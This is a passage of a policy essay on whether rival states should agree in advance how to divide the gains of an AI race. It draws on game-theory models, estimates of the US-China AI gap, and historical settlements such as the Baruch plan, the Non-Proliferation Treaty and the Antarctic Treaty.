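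We can use their formulas to see how much a treaty might help. Suppose the two states are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. If the winner gets 100 units and the loser gets nothing, a state whose rival has paused will also pause only if a catastrophe would do it at least 159 units of harm. If a treaty gives the winner 70 units and the loser 30, the threshold falls to 34.

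A treaty that makes a pause possible doesn't guarantee one. If its rival is racing, a state will race too unless it would lose at least 886 units in a catastrophe, or 325 with a 70/30 treaty. If each would lose between 34 and 325 units, two states with that treaty might both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do, so they would still need some way to reassure each other.

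The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause, because it has little hope of winning unless it takes risks. If its rival would win 88% of the time when both behave alike, it will join a pause only if it would lose at least 356 units in a catastrophe. The split lowers this threshold to 112 units.

Roussel and colleagues think governments have become more worried about catastrophe since 2023, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence that people worry more, but it doesn't show that any government would give up a lead. Their paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. It assumes that each state makes only one decision in the race, and that the danger ends when one of them succeeds, though the loser could still cause a disaster if it carried on with its own programme.

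In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, Tan (2026) doubts that a greater fear of catastrophe will stop anyone from deploying AGI. He considers two states that must each decide whether to deploy it before the other does. If a catastrophe is equally likely whoever deploys first, and would hurt both equally, a state can't protect itself by letting its rival go first, so the severity of the catastrophe has no effect on its choice.

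He finds that sharing the prize can still remove the rush. The loser must get at least this share:

(1 − π) × D / (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D)

Here π is the probability that the AI is safe, D is the harm a catastrophe would do to each state, and I is the cost of deploying the AI. If π is 80%, D is 100 and I is 10, the loser needs 40%.

With those figures, the two states together would do best to wait until the technology is worth 62.5 units. If the loser gets nothing, they will rush to deploy once it is worth 12.5. A 70/30 split makes them wait until it is worth 31.25, and a 60/40 split makes them wait until 62.5. As the damage from a catastrophe rises, the split needed to make them wait until the jointly best point approaches 50/50.

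Tan disagrees with Roussel's team about whether fear helps because they make different assumptions about what happens if a state holds back. Tan assumes that the state's rival will deploy anyway, while Roussel's team allows that both might hold back. Tan's assumption seems more realistic near the end of a race, when a state may expect its rival to deploy within weeks. Earlier on, the states may still have time to stop together. Both models support sharing, but an early agreement is more likely to make use of the fear too.

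Sharing the benefits doesn't remove every reason to race. Each state may believe that its own AI would be safer than its rival's, which Tan calls the "Saviour's Trap". Suppose each thinks its own AI has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. With the same costs as before, each would still prefer to deploy first even if they had agreed to split the benefits equally. They would need safety tests that both accept as well as a treaty on shares.

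### Fixed shares and shares that depend on position

So far, the states have fixed the winner's and loser's shares in advance, but they could instead let the shares depend on how far one side is ahead of the other. *Racing to Ruin* gives an example of how much this could matter. Each firm has a share of a market, and its profits also grow as its own technology improves. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the more advanced firm's technology improves.

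With the values Fudenberg and Koh use in one illustration, two firms that each have a fixed half of the market stop at a technology level of about 1.0, after running a 22% risk of disaster. If a firm can increase its share by getting ahead, the more advanced one stops between 1.9 and 3.5, after a risk of 44% to 78%. With fixed shares, each firm still develops the technology for a while because it profits from improvements, but it no longer has the extra incentive of gaining share by getting ahead of its rival.

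*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win the prize.

| How the labs choose their speed | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
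|---|---|---|
| Each lab competes for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize doesn't depend on who finishes first | 55 months | 12% |
| All labs follow a common rule that is best for them together | 69 months | 6% |

Most of the reduction comes from making the prize independent of speed. The labs still go somewhat faster than they would under a common rule, because each counts only its own losses from a catastrophe. In another calculation, Gan halves the share of the labs' future value that depends on winning, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 48.7%.

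Gan chose these figures to illustrate the model and didn't estimate them from real labs. He also set the importance of finishing first so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, which builds in a strong effect of the prize. In the main example, removing the competition for the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 69% if the racing labs have a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. With the original 75% chance, it is only 39% if each lab already takes everyone's losses into account before the competition is removed.

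Safety commitments have a weaker effect in the model if they don't change the prize for finishing first. Gan gives the example of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't reduce what they gain by finishing first, so he expects it to lower the risk without slowing the race.

### Racing towards a negotiating date

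None of these models includes a date when the rivals will bargain, but we can adapt the simple contest. Suppose the two states agree in 2030 to divide 100 units in 2035, in proportion to the computing power each has built. A state that spends x on computers while its rival spends y will get 100 × x / (x + y).

Each state could expect the same, on average, from a winner-takes-all race, so each spends 25, just as it would have without the agreement. The treaty protects both from losing everything, but it doesn't slow them down.

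The treaty could speed up the race if its terms reward a lead more steeply. Suppose a state with 60% of the computers would get about 65% of the total, because the leading side can bargain harder. Under a contest formula that produces this split, each state spends 37.5 instead of 25.

A known date would also encourage the states to take risks before it. If safety testing delayed a computer from December 2034 to February 2035, the computer might no longer count in the talks, and the testing itself might not improve the state's bargaining position. Both states would be tempted to build first and test later, and the damage could happen before they slowed down, even if they did so after 2035.

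In Moorhouse's model of two powers, the favourite gets better terms than it would at even odds. A plan to negotiate later therefore gives both powers a reason to become the favourite before the talks.

The same thing can happen while the states are negotiating an early settlement. If the diplomat proposes talks without proposing any shares, each government may try to improve its position before the talks end. She could avoid much of this by suggesting an equal split from the start. If the states insist on basing their shares on computing power, they could use figures from a year before anyone proposed the talks, so that building more computers would not increase a state's share.

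### What decides which effect is stronger

The effect of an early settlement depends mostly on whether a state can increase its share by getting further ahead after the agreement. If it can't, the agreement should slow the race. The more a state can gain, the less the agreement slows the race, and if the rewards for a lead are steep enough, the agreement could speed it up.

A treaty can fix some terms now and leave others for later. Suppose the states agree to split 80 units equally now and to divide the other 20 in 2035 according to their computing power. Each then spends 5 units competing, a fifth of what it would spend if all 100 units were divided by computing power. Keeping some terms open may be worth that spending, depending on what the states leave for later and how they plan to decide it.

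The states also have to believe that fixed shares will stay fixed. If both think there is a 40% chance that the winner of the race will ignore a 70/30 treaty and take everything, the expected gap between winning and losing rises from 40 to 64. Each then spends 16 instead of 10. They would spend the same amount if there were a 40% chance of reopening the treaty and dividing everything by position. A treaty can slow the race even if the states don't fully trust it, but the more they doubt it, the smaller the effect.

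The shares must also cover what the rivals are competing for. An equal division of future income won't do much to slow a government that mainly fears its rival's army or wants to be the only superpower. A treaty that divides resources in space might leave two states racing just as hard for military control on Earth. The settlement may also need to include security guarantees or an explicit agreement to slow down.

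### What could test these predictions

All of these results are theoretical, and no two great powers have divided the gains of an AI race in advance. Some of the figures come from assumptions the modellers chose for convenience, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size.

Researchers could test part of the theory by paying pairs of volunteers to compete for a prize. Each volunteer could go faster by accepting a higher risk that both get nothing, and the researchers would randomly vary the loser's share. If the calming mechanism works, people who are guaranteed more after losing should take fewer risks. The researchers could then tell some pairs that the prize will be divided on a known date according to who is ahead. Those pairs should take more risks as the date approaches, whereas pairs with fixed shares shouldn't. Volunteers competing for small sums may not behave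 like governments, but a failure to find the effect even there would be a reason to doubt the models.

Companies could provide more realistic evidence. If several AI developers agreed to share future profits, observers could check whether they began to test their systems for longer before release. It would be better to compare each company's behaviour before and after it signed than to compare it with companies that didn't sign, because the most cautious developers might sign first. Observers would also need to see whether competitors changed their behaviour at the same time for other reasons.

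The clearest sign that states were racing towards a date would be a surge in chip orders, data centre construction or rocket launches after they announced talks, then a drop once they had settled the terms. A similar surge before talks in which the shares were fixed would suggest another cause.

A serious AI accident could also help settle the disagreement between Tan and Roussel's team. If governments became much more afraid of catastrophe while the rewards for winning stayed the same, Roussel's team would expect a mutual pause to become easier, while Tan would expect the race to continue.

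## Will there be a later chance to settle?

If the diplomat's government turns down her treaty, it is betting that somebody will still want to negotiate after the race. If it loses and asks for talks two years later, its chance of getting them will depend on what it can still offer or threaten, how much the winner has already taken, and what the winner's leaders want.

### What a later window needs

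The losing side needs something the winner wants or fears, both to get a later deal and to hold the winner to an early one, but it doesn't need a large economy. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. He thinks a nuclear-armed coalition with 5% of the world's output might have significant leverage over one with 95%. A country could therefore fall far behind economically and still be able to negotiate, but its position would be much weaker if the winner learned to block its missiles.

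The question under negotiation must also still be open. If the winner has spent two years putting solar power stations into orbit around the Sun, the loser would be asking it to give up orbits it already uses, which is harder than asking it not to take them. Some questions can be settled in this way while others remain open, so the two states might have nothing left to negotiate about the best orbits but still have a lot to negotiate about who may settle other stars.

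Finally, the winner has to be willing to talk. It might talk without any pressure, because its leaders want other countries to accept the result or because enormous wealth has made them generous. Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity makes a neighbour more worth robbing, but also makes a state care less about each extra dollar it could take. Garfinkel argues that people become satisfied quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal. Assadi warns that this depends on current human psychology, which could change.

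These conditions must all hold at the same time, and for long enough to negotiate. If each of the three had an independent 70% chance of holding, all three would hold only about a third of the time.

### When the first project becomes a government

A decisive strategic advantage can eliminate any later chance to settle, because the loser no longer has leverage and the winner can decide the open questions alone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a project could gain such an advantage without setting out to conquer anyone.

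Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it will follow. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board final authority, including the power to change the rules. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board will control systems far more capable than anyone else's. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, stop rivals from developing superintelligence, and take control of resources in space. The board would be deciding what happened to everyone, though nobody would have chosen it as a world government. Others would regain power only if the board chose to give it back, for example by publishing its models. Forethought published the piece as work in progress and calls these examples speculative.

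How much power the project gains depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how little the project needs from outsiders. It also depends on who runs the project. A company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can monitor the company or take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold components needed to make chips, unless the project gave them a copy of the model.

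Forethought favours a project run by several democratic countries, because one run by a single government would be more likely to lead to autocracy. But a coalition would have more military force and might include the whole chip supply chain. Countries outside it would then have less to bargain with and could lose their chance to settle sooner. Forethought recommends giving these countries major benefits and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty. Otherwise, they might steal the model or attack before it was finished.

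### How ten years can become forty

A winner could start with temporary control and extend it. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders may at first only keep themselves in power, and later fix particular laws or values in place.

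Some invented numbers show how powerful this could be. Suppose the first period lasts 10 years, each later period is twice as long as the last, and the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each. They have a 53% chance of staying in power for six periods, or 630 years, but they will almost certainly lose it eventually because the risk never falls. If they instead halve the risk each period, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

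This is a serious problem for a government that plans to wait. Suppose the winner promises to hold talks in ten years, once things have calmed down. Ten years is short compared with the centuries that a settlement might cover, but it may be long enough for the winner to automate its army and police and stop depending on any foreign supplier. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to keep a regime in power forever. Since AGI may be only years or decades away, he thinks a government could probably already start a process that leads to such a regime.

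### Taking what nobody can take back

A leader can also end the chance of a later settlement by claiming resources before anyone has agreed how to share them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several examples on Earth. A country with a temporary technological lead could secure rare minerals and the best sites for generating power before others realised how valuable they were. It could also build huge solar farms on the high seas, where the law is unclear and other countries might find it hard to remove them.

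Space offers much more to take, and a small head start there could matter for a long time. Suppose two states build factories in space that can make more factories, and each state's industry doubles every six months. If one starts two years before the other, it will have 16 times as much industry. Because both grow at the same rate, that ratio will hold until the leader runs short of materials or energy. By then, the leader may hold most of the best sites.

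Settling other stars might be even harder to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun gives off in a minute. At that speed, probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade. Star systems also seem easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first might keep them indefinitely. If the two states signed a treaty five years after one of them launched its probes, the treaty would affect those probes only if that state chose to call them back.

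Other countries might have time to object to a seizure inside the Solar System. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these countries would be more likely to intervene, while they still could, if international law clearly forbade exclusive claims. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected states to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement had lasted nearly 60 years with almost no changes, so the next one could still apply when the race ends. An ordinary round of space negotiations could therefore be one of the two rivals' last chances to settle the question of exclusive claims before it becomes enormously important.

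### When people get used to it

Governments also need a reason to spend years on a difficult treaty. An accident might give them one, but public concern could fade before they agreed. Voters might lose interest in who owned the asteroids if AI made their lives more comfortable each year.

People might never become alarmed enough to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "boiling the frog" problem. If each advance is modest, people may not agree that anything serious is happening, even when the advances add up to an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose setting a trigger in advance, such as the point when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. MacAskill's later proposal for a convention also uses a trigger set in advance.

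This would help with the gradual loss of attention, but it wouldn't give the losing side any leverage. Leicht may be right that far more people will care about superintelligence after companies deploy AGI, but their interest could peak only after the leader has become too strong to need a deal.

### What could keep the window open

The losing side has the best chance of later talks if it never falls far behind. Assadi notes that Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% after the Industrial Revolution began there. A similar jump could take the United States or China from about 15% to, say, 95%. But several countries might speed up at almost the same time, and then none would gain an overwhelming advantage.

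Spreading chip production among countries, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, would make this more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also distribute data centres across democratic countries and keep the most advanced AI available to many parties. These measures would help more countries stay relevant, though limiting distribution to democracies would do little for China.

A slower intelligence explosion would also give negotiators more time. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, one way to slow the explosion is to start it earlier. If researchers improved AI software sooner, fewer easy improvements would be left when AI began to improve itself, so the fastest period might be less extreme. The diplomat would then have more time to negotiate during the explosion but less time before it.

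A winner could also invite others to negotiate, as in MacAskill's proposal for a one-month pause and an international convention. He thinks a leading country could pause that long without losing its lead, and its leaders could extend the pause if they needed more time. If the delegates couldn't finish within a month, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again.

He hopes that a little reflection will lead people to want more. One commenter replies that people who want fast progress might oppose even a short pause if they expect its supporters to keep extending it. Another points out that power helps rulers gain more power, but sees no equally obvious reason why a month of reflection would make people want to reflect for longer. This commenter also thinks a series of ever longer constitutions could itself be a gradual lock-in. Perhaps the plan's greatest weakness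 for a losing state is that the state can't make the winner hold the convention or respect its result. A promise to hold one is worth more if the winner made it publicly during the race and still needs something from the other countries.

There may also be no intelligence explosion. Forethought lists the possibility that AI progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and governments adapt to the changes easily. The rivals could then negotiate for decades, with a much better idea of what they were dividing. They might feel less urgency, since neither would expect to lose everything, but a failure to settle would also do them less harm.

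### If nobody ever wins

Even if no country wins, the rivals may never reach a settlement. Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition drives the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He compares this with the spread of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming.

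Assadi thinks three things could prevent this from happening again. A world government could forbid practices that bring an advantage but make life worse, or many states could agree to avoid them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands once had this protection because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

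He uses these possibilities to set a minimum on the chance of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, if neither of the others)

If someone puts these probabilities at 60%, 50% and 50%, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 15%. The formula assumes that competition will determine the future if nothing on the list stops it. It also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. Assadi doesn't argue for particular figures, but he shows that anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident that at least one of the three safeguards will appear.

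In such a future, several powers would survive and none could dominate the rest, so they might still be able to negotiate a settlement centuries later. But competition could gradually change what they wanted. Assadi gives the example of digital minds that easily copy and modify themselves. The ones that worked hardest or spread fastest might replace the others, and they might not care about the same things. If the survivors then agreed on a settlement, it might protect little that the original governments valued. The diplomat therefore can't assume that a long contest between equals would preserve her country's options.

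### How close the rivals are now

The best American AI models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, but estimates of the gap vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single score, found that American developers had built every leading model since 2023. In its data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. CAISI used nine tests, including two that it had reason to think the model hadn't seen in training.

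Other estimates make the race look almost level. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The index also found that American and Chinese models had swapped the lead several times since early 2025. In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

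People disagree partly because they measure the gap in different units. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released two months earlier, scored about 145, which is less than 6% lower. But the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference represents more than seven months of progress. The choice of test also matters, since no Chinese model took the lead on Epoch's measure in 2025.

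The latest report suggests the gap may be widening. On 27 November, Ahmed wrote that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, and mentioned export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models (*As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, The Korea Times, 2026). If Chinese developers do depend on distillation, the size of the gap is partly up to the Americans, who could widen it by restricting access to their best models.

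Individual models can fall in the rankings quickly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third on one index in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September. The lead also moves between American companies. On Epoch's index, Google took it from OpenAI on 31 March 2025, OpenAI took it back on 16 April, and Google was ahead again by November. These changes make it harder to guess which company will win, but they don't make the chances of the United States and China any more equal.

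### How long a capability stays exclusive

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the lag between these models and the best private ones gives a rough idea of how long a developer can keep a capability to itself. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

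These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The private tests may overestimate it, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose technical faults can lower the scores. In a joint British and American test described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did much worse than leading American models at exploiting software flaws, though better than earlier open-weight models. But CAISI warns that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability comes from a single test with 41 tasks.

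The estimated lag in months also depends on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models at irregular intervals, so the estimate depends on which older model one compares with the new one, and prefers to fit smooth trend lines. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to an 8-point gap on its index, or nearly seven months of progress at the long-term rate of 14 points a year. Lags of four and seven months may therefore describe much the same situation.

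### What a lead of a few months means

These estimates suggest that the United States is ahead but that China and the makers of open-weight models can still follow fairly closely. They are much weaker evidence of who could dominate the others later. The tests mostly cover models that companies have released, and a leader might keep a much better one to itself. A country also needs chips to run its models, so if China matched the best American model but had a tenth as many chips, it could run far fewer copies for research.

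The same lag could matter much more during an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI does about as much research as humans, the amount of AI research could grow at least 25-fold a year. If two countries followed that path seven months apart, the leader would at any given time have about 6.5 times as much AI research effort as its rival. With a lag of four months, it would have about three times as much, and with nine months, about 11 times.

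This is enough for a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader can turn research into power quickly enough. If it needs two years to build defences that make its rival's weapons useless, a rival seven months behind will have similar AI long before the leader finishes. If it needs only three months, it will finish before the rival catches up. No test of current models can measure how long this would take, so a small gap today is weak evidence that the two governments will have a chance to settle after the race.

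### Signs that the window is closing

The governments could still watch for changes that make a later settlement less likely. Different people would be in a position to notice each one:

| Sign | Who could notice it | What might mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the AI research at a leading developer | Its employees, and any auditors or officials it admits | The developer may choose a measure that makes the share look small |
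| The leader keeps its best models for its own use | Government testers with early access | Outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists |
| The leader can make advanced chips without foreign parts | Equipment suppliers and customs officials | A drop in orders may just mean that the leader has a stockpile |
| The leader can block missiles or hide its data centres | Intelligence agencies | A successful test may not work in a real attack |
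| One country's industry in space starts to grow much faster | Space-tracking networks and rival space agencies | Early construction may look like ordinary mining |
| The leader's rulers extend their terms or automate the police and army | Citizens, courts and journalists | The rulers may describe each step as temporary |
| The leader stops making serious offers | The other side's negotiators | The leader may be bluffing to get better terms |

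The most useful signs appear while the losing side can still respond. The leading developer's employees might see AI take over research many months before foreign governments notice anything, but their employer or government might forbid them to talk about it. A rival country could count rocket launches without anyone's permission, but by the time it saw one country's space industry grow far ahead of the others, the AI research behind that growth might already have enabled the leader to ignore the rival's objections.

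## What happened when earlier settlements were made early or put off?

Governments have faced smaller versions of the diplomat's choice before. Some tried to settle a question before anyone knew how it would turn out, others left it for later, and many settled some questions and postponed others in the same document. The useful points of comparison are what they settled, what they postponed, whether they set a date or procedure for revisiting the postponed questions, whether they did revisit them, and who had become stronger by then.

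### The atomic bomb

In July 1944, a year before the first atomic test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr prepared a memorandum for President Franklin Roosevelt. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about its bomb project and start negotiating international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. Bohr met Roosevelt that August and left believing he had made an impact. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the meeting had mainly made Roosevelt think Bohr might be a security risk.

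The United States made its offer in June 1946, when it had used two atomic bombs and no other country had any. Its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment that no permanent member of the United Nations Security Council could veto.

The order of the steps favoured the Americans. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until near the end. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would guarantee to eliminate its stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its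 uranium and thorium. He said Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that favoured his own side just as much. Like the American plan, it required the other government to give up its main advantage first. All countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and only then consider how to check compliance. Since only the United States had a stock, it would have disarmed before it could be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't building one.

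An earlier American draft, which Robert Oppenheimer helped write, dealt with part of this problem. It would have spread the authority's reactors and other plants across several countries, so that no single country would hold all of them if the system broke down. But it also allowed the United States to continue its atomic work until the authority existed.

In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. The US Department of Energy's official history, *Negotiating International Control*, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

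Neither side had stopped building in the meantime. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's files, notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

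Many Americans had expected their monopoly to last much longer. In 1944, senior science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and they were off by only about a year. But in 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart. The Americans expected to stay ahead and the Soviets expected to catch up, so neither had much reason to accept the other's terms, like the overconfident bargainers in Yildiz's model.

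The failure of Baruch's plan doesn't show whether an early settlement would have worked. The plan came in 1946, after one side had already won the first stage of the race and later than Bohr had wanted to start. But an earlier start might have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several sufficient causes. The two governments distrusted each other, and many American officials wanted the bomb to deter the large Soviet army in Europe. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan.

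The United States and the Soviet Union did negotiate limits on nuclear weapons from the 1960s onwards, when each could do the other terrible damage. The number of nuclear weapons had already grown from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, so it was too late to prevent the arms race that Bohr had warned about.

### The United Nations and Poland's borders

Roosevelt was more willing to move early on a new world organisation. He didn't want to repeat the experience of Woodrow Wilson, who negotiated the League of Nations after the First World War and then failed to get it through the Senate. The major Allies drafted most of the United Nations Charter in 1944 and agreed on the voting rules at Yalta in February 1945. Delegates from 50 countries signed it that June, while the war with Japan continued.

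The Allies knew by then that they would win, so this wasn't a bargain between rivals who might each lose everything. But they still needed one another. The United States wanted Soviet help against Japan, for example, and Stalin promised it at the same conference where he accepted the voting rules. Such an agreement would probably have been harder to reach two years later, when the Cold War had begun.

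The UN Charter gave five countries permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto. Some smaller countries disliked this, and the Charter gave them a chance to reopen the question. Under Article 109, if nobody had called a conference to review the Charter within ten years, the General Assembly had to consider calling one. In 1955, the Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time", but it has never held one. Any change to the Charter needs the approval of all five permanent members, so they could let the date pass without risking their seats or vetoes. The deadline put the question back on the agenda but didn't give the countries that wanted a change any more power to get it.

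In December 1941, with German troops close to Moscow, Stalin asked Britain to recognise the borders he had held before Germany invaded, which took in the Baltic states and eastern Poland. Roosevelt's government wanted to leave territorial questions until the end of the war, and the treaty that Britain and the Soviet Union signed in 1942 did not cover them.

By the time of the Yalta conference, the Soviet army had occupied almost all of Poland. Roosevelt and Churchill accepted a Polish eastern border close to the one Stalin wanted, but left the western border to a future peace conference. At Potsdam in the summer of 1945, the Allies put off the western border again but placed the disputed German land under Polish administration. Poland settled the land with its own citizens, and millions of Germans fled or were expelled. The final settlement with Germany, in 1990, confirmed the border that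 had been there for 45 years.

Waiting clearly strengthened whoever occupied the territory. It is less clear that Roosevelt would have done better by settling in 1942. He would have had to approve Stalin's earlier conquests, and he might have got nothing reliable in return. At Yalta, Stalin promised free elections in Poland, but the Poles didn't get them. He might also have broken an earlier promise about the rest of Poland once his army was there.

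### Nuclear weapons after 25 years

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their weapons if they joined, while every other country that joined promised not to acquire any. In exchange, those other countries got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

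The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely. Italy, West Germany and some other countries without nuclear weapons were reluctant to renounce them for ever without knowing how the world would change. As a compromise, they agreed that twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, its members would hold a conference and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

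The conference to decide whether to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in 1995, as the treaty required. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and the United States was much stronger relative to its rivals than it had been in 1968. But every member had one vote, so countries without nuclear weapons could bargain. They obtained a stronger process for reviewing the treaty, a commitment to finish a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution on making the Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The conference then extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

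Governments finished the text of the nuclear test ban on time, but it still isn't in force, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-free zone. The countries without nuclear weapons had already agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and so had given up their best opportunity to withhold agreement until the nuclear-armed countries kept their commitments.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows an unusually direct comparison between postponing a decision with a deadline and postponing one without. Its members had to decide on the treaty's duration in a particular year, and they did. They also promised to pursue disarmament but set no deadline, and all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. The deadline can't explain all of that difference, because extending a treaty is far easier than abolishing nuclear weapons. A deadline for disarmament might have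 passed without disarmament, just as the UN Charter's date for considering a review passed without a review.

### Antarctica

In the 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own. Nobody could find a division that all of them would accept.

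The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left unsettled who owned Antarctica. No country had to give up its claim or recognise anyone else's. While the treaty was in force, nobody could make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country did there would strengthen its case. The twelve signatories also banned military activity and nuclear explosions and agreed to let one another inspect their bases.

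The rule that activity couldn't strengthen a claim was especially important because it removed the usual reason to race for position before the next negotiation. A country could build a research station without alarming the others.

The Antarctic Treaty allowed any of its main members to call for a review conference once it had been in effect for thirty years. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that this provision may have made the treaty possible, since the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. No member has called for a conference since it became possible in 1991.

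The Antarctic Treaty's members later returned to mining, the question with the most value at stake. In 1988, after six years of talks, they agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under strict rules. Australia and France refused to sign it the following year, after oil spills in Alaska and off Antarctica had increased public concern about the environment. In 1991, the members adopted a protocol that banned mining altogether. They can review the ban from 2048, but it doesn't expire then.

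The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which left mineral rights unsettled, is probably the best example of what deferral can achieve. If the signatories had divided the minerals then, the new owners might have fought any later ban on mining. Because nobody owned the minerals, governments could act on a concern for the environment that had been much weaker thirty years before. But waiting was unusually safe because mining in Antarctica was too expensive to be worthwhile, so no country could use the delay to become dominant there. The owners of a new AI system might gain more in one year than any country could have gained from Antarctica in thirty.

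### The Moon

The Outer Space Treaty is closer to an agreement made during a race. Countries began signing it on 27 January 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both trying to land people on the Moon. The first crewed landing was still two and a half years away, and nobody could be sure which country would make it.

Both governments agreed that no country could claim the Moon or any other part of outer space as its territory. The Americans kept to this after they won. They planted a flag in 1969 but claimed no land.

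The Outer Space Treaty shows that rivals can give up a possible prize before they know who will win it. It is much weaker evidence about whether a winner will keep a promise that requires giving up something valuable. Nobody knew how to make money from lunar territory, and the United States kept the prestige that both governments had been racing for. Landing first also gave it no practical way to keep others off the Moon. The two sides may have been able to agree because the question of lunar territory mattered little at the time.

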